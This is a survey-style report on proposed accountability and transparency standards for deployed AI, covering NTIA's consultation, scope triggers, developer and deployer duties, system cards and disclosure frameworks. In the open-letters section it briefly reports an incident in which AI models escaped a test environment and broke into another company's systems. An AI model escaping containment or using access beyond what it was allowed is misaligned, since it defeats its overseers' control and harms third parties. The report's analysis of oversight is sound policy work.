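# Accountability and transparency standards for deployed AI systems proposed by industry and civil society

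## What it means to be accountable for a deployed AI system

Accountability and transparency standards for artificial intelligence set out what the organisations behind an AI system must disclose, test, report and put right, and who can make them do it. Governments have made some of these standards law. Many others exist only as proposals from companies and their trade associations, rights organisations, or groups concerned about the safety of the most capable systems. The proposals range from short lists of principles to draft statutes.

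### Models, systems and the people around them

A model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer or a job application into a score. A deployed system is a model used in a particular setting, together with the instructions, data, software and staff around it. One model can be part of thousands of systems, and a fault that does no harm in a homework helper may, in another system, lose someone a job.

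Suppose an employer screens applicants with software from a small vendor, which built it on a large AI company's language model. The AI company is the model's developer. The employer is a deployer, because it uses the tool in its own decisions. The vendor is both, since it deploys the AI company's model and develops the screening tool. The recruiter who reads the scores is the user. The applicant, who may never learn that software did the scoring, is an affected person, meaning anyone for whom the output has consequences.

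In 2023 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, consulted the public on questions such as who should answer for a tool that marks down older applicants, and found good arguments for holding either developers or deployers responsible. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) explains that developers make the critical early decisions and know things about a model that others do not, while deployers choose the context, and some risks appear only there. A deployer who fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) also becomes a developer. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told NTIA that regulators should concentrate on whoever operates the system. NTIA preferred to assign responsibility according to each organisation's role, with developers telling deployers what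 a system is for and deployers reporting back on what it does. That seems reasonable, though the tool's vendor and the AI company could still blame each other.

### Accountability as a relationship

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal or even a journalist. This definition is narrower than the usage in policy discussions, where "accountability" often means little more than good behaviour. Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He was writing about the European Union's institutions, but his definition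 also works well in other settings.

Scholars disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include the threat of sanctions. Bovens thought it should, because although a forum need not punish anyone, an actor it could never punish is only volunteering information. He chose the softer word "consequences" because forums sometimes reward actors, and because ombudsmen in many countries get people compensation without being able to impose formal sanctions. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. The same division of labour matters for AI, where the outside researchers and auditors who find a fault usually have no power to make a company fix it.

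Unlike Bovens's public bodies, such as ministries, companies have no forum by constitutional design. A software company answers to its shareholders, to courts when someone sues, and to regulators in certain sectors, but someone must create any further duty to answer. Bovens accepted self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, so a company's pledge can count as accountability if someone can question the company about it and the company may face consequences.

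Publishing information does not by itself make a developer accountable. Suppose a developer releases a system card, a document describing a system's tests, limits and safeguards, for a tool that screens applicants. The card reports that the tool failed a test for age bias. No one is required to read the card, a rejected applicant who reads it has no right to an answer from the developer, and the developer can keep selling the tool. Bovens argues that openness does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by a specific forum. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (NTIA, 2024) calls disclosure an "accountability input" whose effect depends on liability law, regulation and customers able to act on what they learn. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) extends this argument to audits, whose findings have no effect until a forum understands and uses them. Disclosure is still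 useful because a forum needs information to make a judgment.

Bovens treated accountability as looking back at conduct and classed consultation beforehand as participation. This complicates applying his account to AI, because much AI policy concerns what happens before release. But he also noted that parliamentary committees can make ministers justify their position before a European meeting, and make them change it if the justification fails. A developer who must defend a decision to release a system is in much the same position.

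### Five questions for any proposal

Bovens's definition yields five questions.

1. Who owes the duty? Bovens described a "problem of many hands": when a decision passes through many people, outsiders struggle to work out who did what. Courts often get round it by holding the whole organisation to account. That helps less when the hands belong to three different companies, as in the hiring case.
2. To whom? A regulator, a customer, a court and an affected person will each want different information and apply different criteria. "The public" is a weak answer, because interest groups and citizen panels often have no means of judging or sanctioning anybody.
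3. On what evidence? The company's own summary is one possibility. Test results, internal records and direct access to the system are others.
4. By what standard? Bovens considered legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, because courts work from detailed written rules. An examiner who has to decide whether a system is "fair", with no further guidance, has much more room to reach a convenient answer.
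5. With what consequence, and who can impose it?

Bovens asked four questions about accountability: who gives an account, to whom, about what, and why they feel compelled to give it. The last question matters for deployed AI systems because a company can usually drop a duty it took on voluntarily.

Two submissions to NTIA show how these questions apply. Data & Society (2023), a research institute, wanted developers to document the expected impacts of their systems and submit the documentation, or a summary, to a government agency. The agency would require consultation with people the system might affect, and would make developers address harms that design changes could reduce. This proposal identifies an actor, a forum, evidence and a consequence, but gives the least detail on the standard. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2023) started instead from a definition by the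 Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which accountable organisations ensure the "proper functioning" of their systems and demonstrate it, though the definition does not specify to whom.

### Who makes proposals, and in what form

Trade associations such as SIIA, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which has its own accountability framework, speak for many firms. Developers also act together, as in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made joint commitments at the White House, including independent testing and the watermarking of AI-generated content. Standards bodies such as the engineers' institute IEEE write technical procedures. Rights organisations, among them the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), start with concerns about discrimination, privacy and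 surveillance. Safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety are most concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Bodies like the Partnership on AI include both companies and non-profits.

Proposals from industry and civil society differ in force. Principles set out aims, and pledges commit only the companies that sign them. Technical standards describe procedures in enough detail for someone to check them, and model laws are texts that legislators can adopt. Campaign demands, such as European civil society groups' 2021 statement on the EU's draft AI law, list what lawmakers should forbid or guarantee.

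*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 frameworks by governments, standards bodies and research organisations, and found that common terms like "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) referred to different activities by different actors. It sorted the measures into four groups. One of them, "Transparency & Accountability", has six parts: system documentation, risk disclosure, incident reporting, governance disclosure, third-party access, and user rights and recourse. By Bovens's measure this group is mostly transparency, because the first five parts provide information and only the last, which includes remedies for people a system has affected, comes close to a consequence.

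### From early audits to the NTIA consultation

Outsiders did much of the early work of holding deployed AI systems to account. The news organisation ProPublica examined risk scores in criminal sentencing in 2016, and Gender Shades, an MIT Media Lab project, tested commercial face-analysis software in 2018. Neither had a contract with the companies involved. US government frameworks followed. The Government Accountability Office published one for federal agencies in June 2021, the White House issued its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

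NTIA had begun its own work on AI accountability by the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT was a household name. On 13 April 2023 it published 34 questions about audits, assessments, certifications and other ways of holding companies to account. It received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals writing for themselves and roughly 175 from organisations or their representatives. Of the organisational comments, 48% came from industry, 37% from non-profit advocates and 15% from academic and other research bodies.

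NTIA published its conclusions in March 2024. In the chapter *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024), it listed ten areas of agreement among commenters and described the support for them as only a "significant plurality (if not majority)." Commenters wanted common standards for evaluation, better access for evaluators, more people trained to do the work and a larger federal role. They also broadly agreed that duties should grow with risk. NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024) cites university researchers, the software association BSA, the data company Palantir and Wall Street's trade body as supporters of this view. The agreement is probably this broad partly because the principle is vague. Some commenters measured risk by what a system is used for and others by how capable the model is. These two measures would put the heaviest duties on quite different companies.

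The sharpest disagreement was over whether accountability measures should be mandatory, and it did not divide neatly between industry and civil society. According to NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), the trade union federation AFL-CIO asked for mandatory audits and Data & Society for a mandatory framework. The AI developer Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, and the accounting firm PwC, which sells outside assurance, wanted companies either to disclose such assurance or to explain that they had none. The Business Roundtable, the Consumer Technology Association, OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) favored voluntary measures. The Chamber asked for a flexible process that was "voluntary, risk-based, and multi-stakeholder". OpenAI's position is less clear, because its submission also considered requiring risk assessments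 before deployment.

Another reading of the comments was much more favorable to industry. Sridhar and McComiskey, in *Spilling the Tea on AI Accountability* (2023), sampled the submissions and reported an "overwhelming consensus" that self-regulation is preferable to government standard-setting. They worked at BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes, and they did not explain how they chose the sample. Their finding is hard to reconcile with NTIA's list of commenters who asked for binding rules. Their account of the disagreements is more useful, covering disputes over whether required audits should be internal or external, whether government should license high-risk systems, and whether the United States needs a new AI regulator.

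### The objection to relying on audits

Some critics thought NTIA was asking about the wrong tools. They included Kak and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of large technology companies. Two days before the consultation opened, they wrote in *Confronting Tech Power* (2023) that neither audits nor access to company data should be "the primary policy response" to the harms of AI. They wanted bans, moratoria, and rules that make a company show its product is fit for release, as a drug maker must.

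In a chapter on algorithmic accountability for the AI Now Institute, Kak and Myers West set out several objections to relying on audits. Nobody had agreed what auditors should look for, so a company or its auditor could steer towards the least threatening issues. Outside audits made researchers and communities with few resources responsible for finding harm. Large companies had taken the lead in designing audit tools, which let them treat audits as a cost of doing business. As evidence that weak procedures displace strong rules, Kak and Myers West pointed to a facial recognition law that Washington State passed with Microsoft's support. The law required audits and stakeholder engagement, although many advocates had wanted to ban police use outright.

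The first of these complaints is strong. It concerns one of the five questions, the standard, which open-ended audits lack. The institute itself contrasted such audits with regulators' inspections, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago, in which officials tested the company's algorithms against a specific legal rule. The claim about displacement is shakier. Washington State's legislature chose audits over a ban, but that doesn't show it would have passed the ban if audits had not been an option. The alternative also has a difficulty. If a company must prove that its system is fit for release, somebody competent has to check the proof, and that looks a lot like an audit, though its result would go to a regulator.

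Other civil society groups raised a milder form of the objection. Conner, Shahi and colleagues (2023), at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, quoted it in their submission to NTIA. They expected audits, certifications and assessments to play a key early role, but argued that these were insufficient without direct regulation, including government review of some high-risk systems before deployment and a ban on certain dangerous uses. Consumer Reports likewise asked for bans and individual due process rights in addition to independent testing.

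NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) describes accountability as a chain in which information about a system supports independent evaluation, and evaluation feeds into consequences through liability, regulation and the market. One of its eight recommendations was that federal agencies should require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems as needed. Alan Davidson, who ran the agency, compared these to the financial audits of public companies and told reporters that a working audit system could take years to build, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*. NTIA recommended no bans, and on liability it asked only that agencies work with stakeholders on recommendations for applying existing rules to AI and supplementing them where needed.

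## Which systems, companies and harms the proposals cover

Every proposal has a trigger, a rule that decides whether it applies. A company the trigger doesn't cover has no obligations under the proposal, however strict its other rules are. Some triggers depend on the size of the model or the company, some on a list of uses, some on whether the system affects a decision about a person, and some on the type of product.

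### Computing power, spending and revenue

Groups worried about frontier models usually want a threshold that singles out the largest developers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations and that spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each word-piece of training text. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion word-pieces, would therefore just exceed the computing threshold.

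This trigger is easy to apply because a developer knows its computing budget before training starts. ARI also counts a developer's internal use of a model as deployment, arguing that a model can become dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. But ARI concedes that computing power is an imperfect proxy for capability. As training methods improve, models below the threshold may match today's most capable ones, so ARI wants the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability. Read literally, the spending condition would also exempt a developer that stopped training for a year, even if its customers went on using its old models.

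Other texts use company size. California's 2025 frontier law, SB 53, has the same 10²⁶ threshold but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet on sale would not have those duties. Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal could cover such a laboratory because it suggests a cut-off of either roughly $100 million in annual revenue or roughly $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

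### Lists of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists areas of use that lawmakers consider high-risk, including education, employment, credit, policing and border control. The employment entry covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

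Trade associations tend to favor rules that apply to a list of high-risk uses. Abbate (2025), in *Testimony of Bethany Abbate on Behalf of the Software Information Industry Association*, told state legislators to concentrate on high-risk uses and to adopt uniform definitions, so that companies would not face a different rule in every state. A list is predictable, exempts most products, and applies to both small and large companies, but it covers only the uses that lawmakers thought of. It also doesn't guarantee quick implementation. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions a political agreement in May 2026 to delay implementation of the European law, which uses a list.

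### Consequential decisions

Colorado's 2024 AI Act defined its scope by a system's effect on people. It would have covered any AI system that "makes or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Colorado repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, covers "automated decision-making technology" that companies use to "materially influence" such decisions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI developer xAI delays it.

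Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the areas in which the law covers decisions: employment, housing, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. The technology must also process personal data and produce an output such as a prediction, recommendation or classification.

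The software association BSA agrees that laws should focus on systems that decide people's "important life opportunities", but it thought six of the bill's definitions too broad, including the one for "materially influences". In later comments on the law's implementing rules, BSA asked for tools that summarise meetings to be clearly excluded. Such a tool could still affect a hiring decision if an employer used it to summarise job interviews and picked a candidate from the summaries.

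The maker of that summariser might have no duties in any case. Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race*, written before the governor signed the bill, explains that developer duties apply only where the developer marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the tool for consequential decisions, or learns that someone is using it for them. This spares developers from answering for uses they could not have known about, but it also gives them a reason not to find out how their tools are used.

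### Types of product

Some rules cover a specific type of product. California's 2025 companion chatbot law, SB 243, applies to systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots and some other systems. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media have pushed for rules on companion chatbots, which small firms can build cheaply on another developer's model. The boundary of this category is unclear, though, because many people also confide in general-purpose assistants.

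Agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are even harder to define. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five civil society coalitions wrote after a United Nations meeting on AI governance, describes assistants "capable of operating across diverse applications, devices, and operating systems" and calls for an accountable person in the workflow. A law that used that wording to set its scope would cover a phone assistant that moves calendar entries. Industry also objects to product rules because they accumulate. BSA opposed separate California bills on AI in call centres and in employment decisions, arguing that they would add unnecessary complexity.

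### Three systems against four triggers

The table applies one example of each trigger to three invented systems. A mid-sized employer buys a hiring screener from a small vendor. A firm of twelve people sells a text-based companion chatbot. A leading developer sells a coding agent, built on its own largest model, that writes and runs software.

| System | Computing power and spending (ARI's plan) | List of high-risk uses (EU AI Act) | Consequential decision (Colorado, 2026) | Type of product (California's companion law) |
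|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring screener | No. Neither the vendor nor the employer trains frontier models. | Yes. The list includes filtering job applications. | Yes, if the score materially influences who gets the job. | No |
| Companion chatbot | No. The firm is far too small. | Probably not. Friendship is not on the list. | No. It makes no decision about a job, loan or home. | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes, even if only the developer's own staff use it. | Not for ordinary programming. | Not for ordinary programming. | No |

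No single trigger covers the chatbot, the coding agent and the screener. Covering all three requires a different kind of rule for each, with either the list or the decision test for the screener. Lawmakers do combine triggers. The EU's act, for example, has a separate tier for general-purpose models, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If the screener runs on a frontier model, ARI's plan would cover that model's developer, but for reasons unrelated to the rejected applicant.

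### Which harms count

ARI's plan would require developers to address five areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; offensive hacking; the automation of AI research; harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns; and autonomy, including loss of human control. A regulator could add areas but not remove any. Discrimination is not on the list, so a developer could comply fully even if its model scored applicants lower for being older.

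Discrimination was a central concern of Colorado's 2024 act. The 2026 law drops the duty to prevent it, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and also the requirement to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin. The remaining provisions mostly cover information, documentation and some consumer rights. Companion chatbot rules cover a different kind of consumer harm, such as emotional dependence or a bad response to a user who talks about suicide.

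Proposals from labour and human rights groups cover earlier stages of a system's life. The five coalitions want mandatory human rights and environmental assessments along the whole supply chain, including mining, energy use and the treatment of workers. None of the four triggers covers harm to a worker who labels violent images for a training set, because that harm happens before the system produces any output to regulate. In *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Linis-Dinco (2026) rejects even guidance written for the supply chain, arguing that it treats exploitation as a business risk for companies to manage.

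Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that risk lists look objective but reflect choices about what to name and measure, and that treating risk as a technical problem pushes rights and remedies aside. ARI's list gives some support for this, since ARI considered what developers can currently test when it chose its five areas. But testing ability can't fully explain why the list leaves out hiring, because anyone with the data can compare how often a screening tool passes older and younger applicants. Hiring is excluded by ARI's other criterion, relevance to public safety or national security. That criterion is defensible for a law about a handful of companies but a poor choice for a general AI law.

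The camps overlap more than their argument makes it seem. The coalitions' list of uses to ban or suspend includes AI that meaningfully helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as well as mass biometric surveillance and social scoring.

### Four open letters

Between July and October 2026, four groups published open letters asking for more oversight of AI. Pielemeier (2026) compared them in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which brings together technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors. GNI also co-leads the project behind one of the letters, so Pielemeier is comparing them as a participant.

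| Letter | Authors | Signatories | Main priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | Employees of frontier AI companies, with help from two non-profits | 1,386 employees | Tools that would make it possible to slow frontier development |
| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September) | AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society representatives | Independent evaluators working inside every frontier company |
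| *Trust Needs Evidence* (October) | Researchers at two US think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations | 141 academics, civil society leaders, company staff and officials | Independent evaluation under shared international standards |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* (October) | MAP-AI, a project of GNI and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi | 84 academics, organisations and technical experts, mostly from the global majority | Rules grounded in human rights law, made with wide participation |

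The letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not ask for a slowdown now. The worry is that AI systems will soon do most AI research, and that progress will then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the letter followed an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

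OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the open letter from frontier lab employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough count from the day it appeared, in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz thought the wording was about as strong as it could be without losing signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, called the letter too soft and doubted that "oversight" would do much about machines that improve themselves. The letter is a thin accountability proposal because it creates no duty for any company. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed it, came closer to proposing one in a separate statement, which asked for domestic transparency about training, internal deployment and safeguards as a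 first step.

*Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* has the widest scope of the four. MAP-AI welcomes the warnings from AI companies' leaders and staff, but says they should reinforce, not displace, concern about harms that researchers and journalists have documented for years: biased outputs, exploited data workers, environmental damage, surveillance and unlawful military uses. MAP-AI wants governments to base their AI rules on international human rights law and make them through open processes. It prefers several overlapping initiatives to one comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator. It also says companies should follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and GNI's own principles.

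All three invented systems would fall under such an approach, but enforcement is difficult because the UN principles and the OECD guidelines do not bind companies by themselves. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) reports that the OECD said at a UN panel in Geneva that companies already have the due diligence framework they need, and that the problem lies in harmonised implementation and enforcement.

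Pielemeier found that all four letters treat independent oversight as essential and that three call for shared standards. Few people signed more than one letter, which Pielemeier took as a sign of poor coordination. The overlap is small partly because only employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The camps seem to agree most easily on evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists notable signatories including Joy Buolamwini, who led the Gender Shades tests of face-analysis software, and Daniel Kokotajlo, best known for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

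### Dividing duties between developer and deployer

Proposals also have to specify each company's duties. BSA has argued since 2023 that these should depend on what the company knows and controls. According to BSA, a developer can describe its training data but generally cannot see how a customer uses the product. The customer knows whether it is using the system as intended, how its staff supervise the system and what complaints it receives. BSA also says developers that sell to businesses often cannot know how a customer reached a decision and cannot prevent discrimination in it.

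BSA criticized the Colorado bill for making developers liable for decisions outside their control. In a letter of 5 May 2026, it asked instead for a duty of care, with specific compliance steps for each role. Nine days later, Colorado enacted a law that dropped the earlier duty to prevent discrimination. The trade association ITI also divides responsibilities by role. Its accountability framework adds integrators as a role and calls for companies to share documentation with others in the supply chain, as Burgan reported for the trade publication MeriTalk.

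Civil society groups reply that dividing responsibility neatly between the parties leaves some harms that no party has to answer for. Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, complained that due diligence becomes a compliance exercise that companies finish before the product arrives, and asked how to spread responsibility across the development chain. The Global Network Initiative read-out calls for international work on tracing harms to particular design choices and on sharing accountability when several companies are involved. It also cites doubts from the UN's scientific panel on AI about whether existing liability law can hold transnational companies to account.

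Both sides accept that developers and deployers should each have duties, but they disagree about cases where nobody can tell who was at fault. BSA's argument works well for a single decision, because the screener's vendor cannot know why a recruiter turned down one applicant, but less well for a recurring fault. An employer with forty applicants a month, three of them over 55, will never see a pattern of age bias. A vendor with five hundred such customers could see it, but only if they share their results with the vendor. The developer duties that Reed Smith lists for Colorado go in the other direction, from developer to deployer: documentation, notice of updates, and records kept for three years.

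A developer's claim not to know what its system did is even weaker for the coding agent. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer may have a fuller log of its actions than the customer has, unless their contract bars the developer from viewing the log.

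## Public documentation of models, products and companies

A company's internal records about its AI system include logs like the coding agent's, test results, design decisions and customer complaints. Public documentation is the part of this material that the company releases, usually rewritten and much shorter. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) treats keeping internal records, which helps staff notice risks, as a separate activity from publishing documentation, which helps outsiders compare companies.

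Disclosure can fail at four points. The vendor of a hiring screener, for example, may never have tested it for age bias, so there is nothing to publish. It may have tested the tool but kept the result private. It may have published the result where no employer looks. Or the people who read it may be rejected applicants, who can't choose a different screener, rather than employers, who can buy from another vendor.

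### From datasheets to system cards

Researchers proposed most of the standard forms of documentation in the late 2010s. Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated datasheets, which record how a dataset was built and what it is for, in 2018. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019 to describe a model's intended use, known limitations and performance for different groups of people. The same year, IBM researchers proposed FactSheets, in which a supplier describes a whole AI service. According to *Knowledge Cards* (2026), these forms established the principle that a system should come with documentation of how it was built and how it behaves.

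For the hiring screener, a datasheet would describe the old applications the vendor trained it on. A model card would give pass rates by age group, and a FactSheet might add how long the vendor keeps applicants' data. These forms suit general-purpose models poorly because such models have no single intended use. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original model card guidance doesn't explain how to tie each claimed ability to a particular test and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations.

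Developers of frontier models now publish system cards, which are much longer. Anthropic's cards from 2026 give a good idea of the contents:

- **Versions and safeguards.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that these are one model in two configurations, and that Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.
- **Dangerous capabilities.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its list of tests with those under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks.
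- **Behaviour.** The cards report how often the model deceives people or helps users do harm.
- **Ordinary performance.** This covers benchmarks (standard tests with a score) in areas such as coding and office work.
- **Corrections.** Some cards open with a dated list of changes.

The gaps mostly concern how the developer made the model. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June 2026, *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. An employer choosing a screening tool can probably manage without the parameter count, but a novelist needs to know what is in the training data to find out whether a developer trained on her books.

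The lists of corrections in system cards let readers tell which version of a claim they are citing. Anthropic amended its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication, fixing several figures that carried the wrong model's name. It had also revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview after one day, partly to match the latest report from an outside evaluator, Eleos AI Research. Changes to the system itself are harder to track. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) note in *LAAF* that providers change weights, safety layers and standing instructions after release, so an accurate card can be out of date within a week.

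### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Some forms describe the company instead of a model. The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers that December. The OECD then built a questionnaire to monitor how companies apply the code, and opened it in February 2025.

The first version of the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks; managing risks and information security; transparency about particular systems; company governance and incidents; labelling AI-generated content; safety research; and the wider human interest. A company first decided whether to answer for the whole organisation, particular models or both. Its answers could be any length, and the OECD published them. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, companies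 must attest that their information is accurate to the best of their knowledge and must report at least every 12 months. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD lists participants but stresses that a listing is not an endorsement or certification.

Bogen and colleagues, most of them at the Brookings Institution or the Center for Democracy & Technology, counted 24 reports by late November 2025, while OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives 25 for the first round. Nine of the 24 came from Japan, seven from the United States and the rest from six other countries. Eighteen of the reporting organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

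The reports are hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other pages, which the company can later change or delete. Bogen and colleagues found that some large developers under heavy public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms and pointed readers to policies and system cards they had already published.

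Part of the trouble was that many items on the questionnaire were in effect yes-or-no questions about an organisation's practices, and companies answered yes. They said they had privacy policies but did not explain what those policies do to personal details in training data. Most did not distinguish measures already in place from those they were planning or piloting. They mentioned safety tests but rarely gave an error rate.

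The OECD's own analysis of 20 of the reports, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, was more favourable. According to Zawya's summary, leading developers are taking "significant steps" to make systems more robust and secure. But an analysis of company reports can't establish whether the companies did what they described. The more critical assessment comes from people with some reason to be lenient, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one co-author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time of publication.

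Bogen and colleagues asked for more specific sub-questions, such as who has authority to act when a risk is high and whether safety teams are independent of product teams. They also wanted companies to state which parts of a report outside auditors had checked, who those auditors were and what they found.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026 (OECD, 2026). It separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. This addresses one complaint, that firms that only deploy AI struggled with questions about training. More than 50 organisations pledged to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, along with many small firms and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google were not on the list at launch, although either could still submit. The framework's growth seems to be coming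 from smaller organisations, which will help them learn from one another but provides little information about the few companies with the most powerful models.

### Disclosure written for investors

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from July, is meant to help any company that develops or uses AI decide what to include in the financial and sustainability reports it already writes. It is intended as much for a supermarket chain that screens job applicants with software it bought as for a frontier developer.

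Information belongs in a report if it is material, meaning that leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. Financial materiality concerns investors and lenders. Impact materiality concerns effects on people, society and the environment, for readers such as civil society organisations and governments. A biased screener that costs the supermarket nothing could be material for its impact but not financially. The international standards for investors use financial materiality, and the European sustainability standards use both.

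The draft has four parts:

1. Governance covers who on the board oversees AI, what information reaches them, and whether executives' performance reviews reflect how AI turns out.
2. Strategy covers where risks sit along the chain from data suppliers to customers, and what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses.
3. Management of impacts, risks and opportunities covers what triggers the board's attention or public disclosure, and how people can complain and obtain a remedy.
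4. Metrics and targets cover how the company knows whether any of this works.

One of the strategy prompts is about how contracts, warranties and indemnities divide liability along the chain. Outsiders normally don't see those contracts, so an honest answer would help when the screener's vendor and the AI company blame each other.

Investors can act on disclosures written for them by selling their shares or voting against directors, and in many countries a company that misleads them in a formal report risks a lawsuit or a regulator's penalty. The drawback is that the company makes the first judgement about what is material. The draft creates no new requirements, and Partnership on AI reminds companies that they should disregard any item in a reporting standard if the resulting information isn't material. The draft's table of audiences has columns for investors, civil society and labour, regulators,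 business customers, insurers and safety researchers, but none for individual applicants, who need a notice about their own case more than a corporate report. The draft is meant for testing, and nobody yet knows whether companies will give better answers to its prompts than they gave the OECD.

### Measuring what companies disclose

The most detailed measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others build products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 the model itself, including its risks and release; and 36 its use after release.

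For each indicator, the team wrote down what a sufficient disclosure would contain. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the team assembled reports on the other six from public sources. Two people scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies then had a week to send corrections or new information, and their responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

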